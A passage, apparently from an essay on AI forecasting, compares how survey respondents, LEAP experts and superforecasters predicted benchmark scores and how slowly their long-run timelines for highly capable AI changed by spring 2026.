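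The AI Digest survey supports the same conclusion. Respondents who expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The test is weak because 90% of respondents expected such machines by 2040, which left few real sceptics for comparison.

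Being wrong about test scores has also changed forecasters' long-run views less than one might expect. By spring 2026, AI had beaten several of the LEAP experts' forecasts by years, but their median date for AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all desk work was still 2050. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, they raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 by only 0.2 on a ten-level scale. Superforecasters, who had started lower, raised theirs by 0.39 and now expect AI this capable in 2047.

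An expert who thinks benchmark results are weak evidence about real jobs can reasonably keep a forecast about jobs after getting every benchmark forecast wrong. But the expert then needs some other observation that would count against the long-run view, and few of the questions that have come due so far could provide one. The tournament's next set comes due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, the experts gave that a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.
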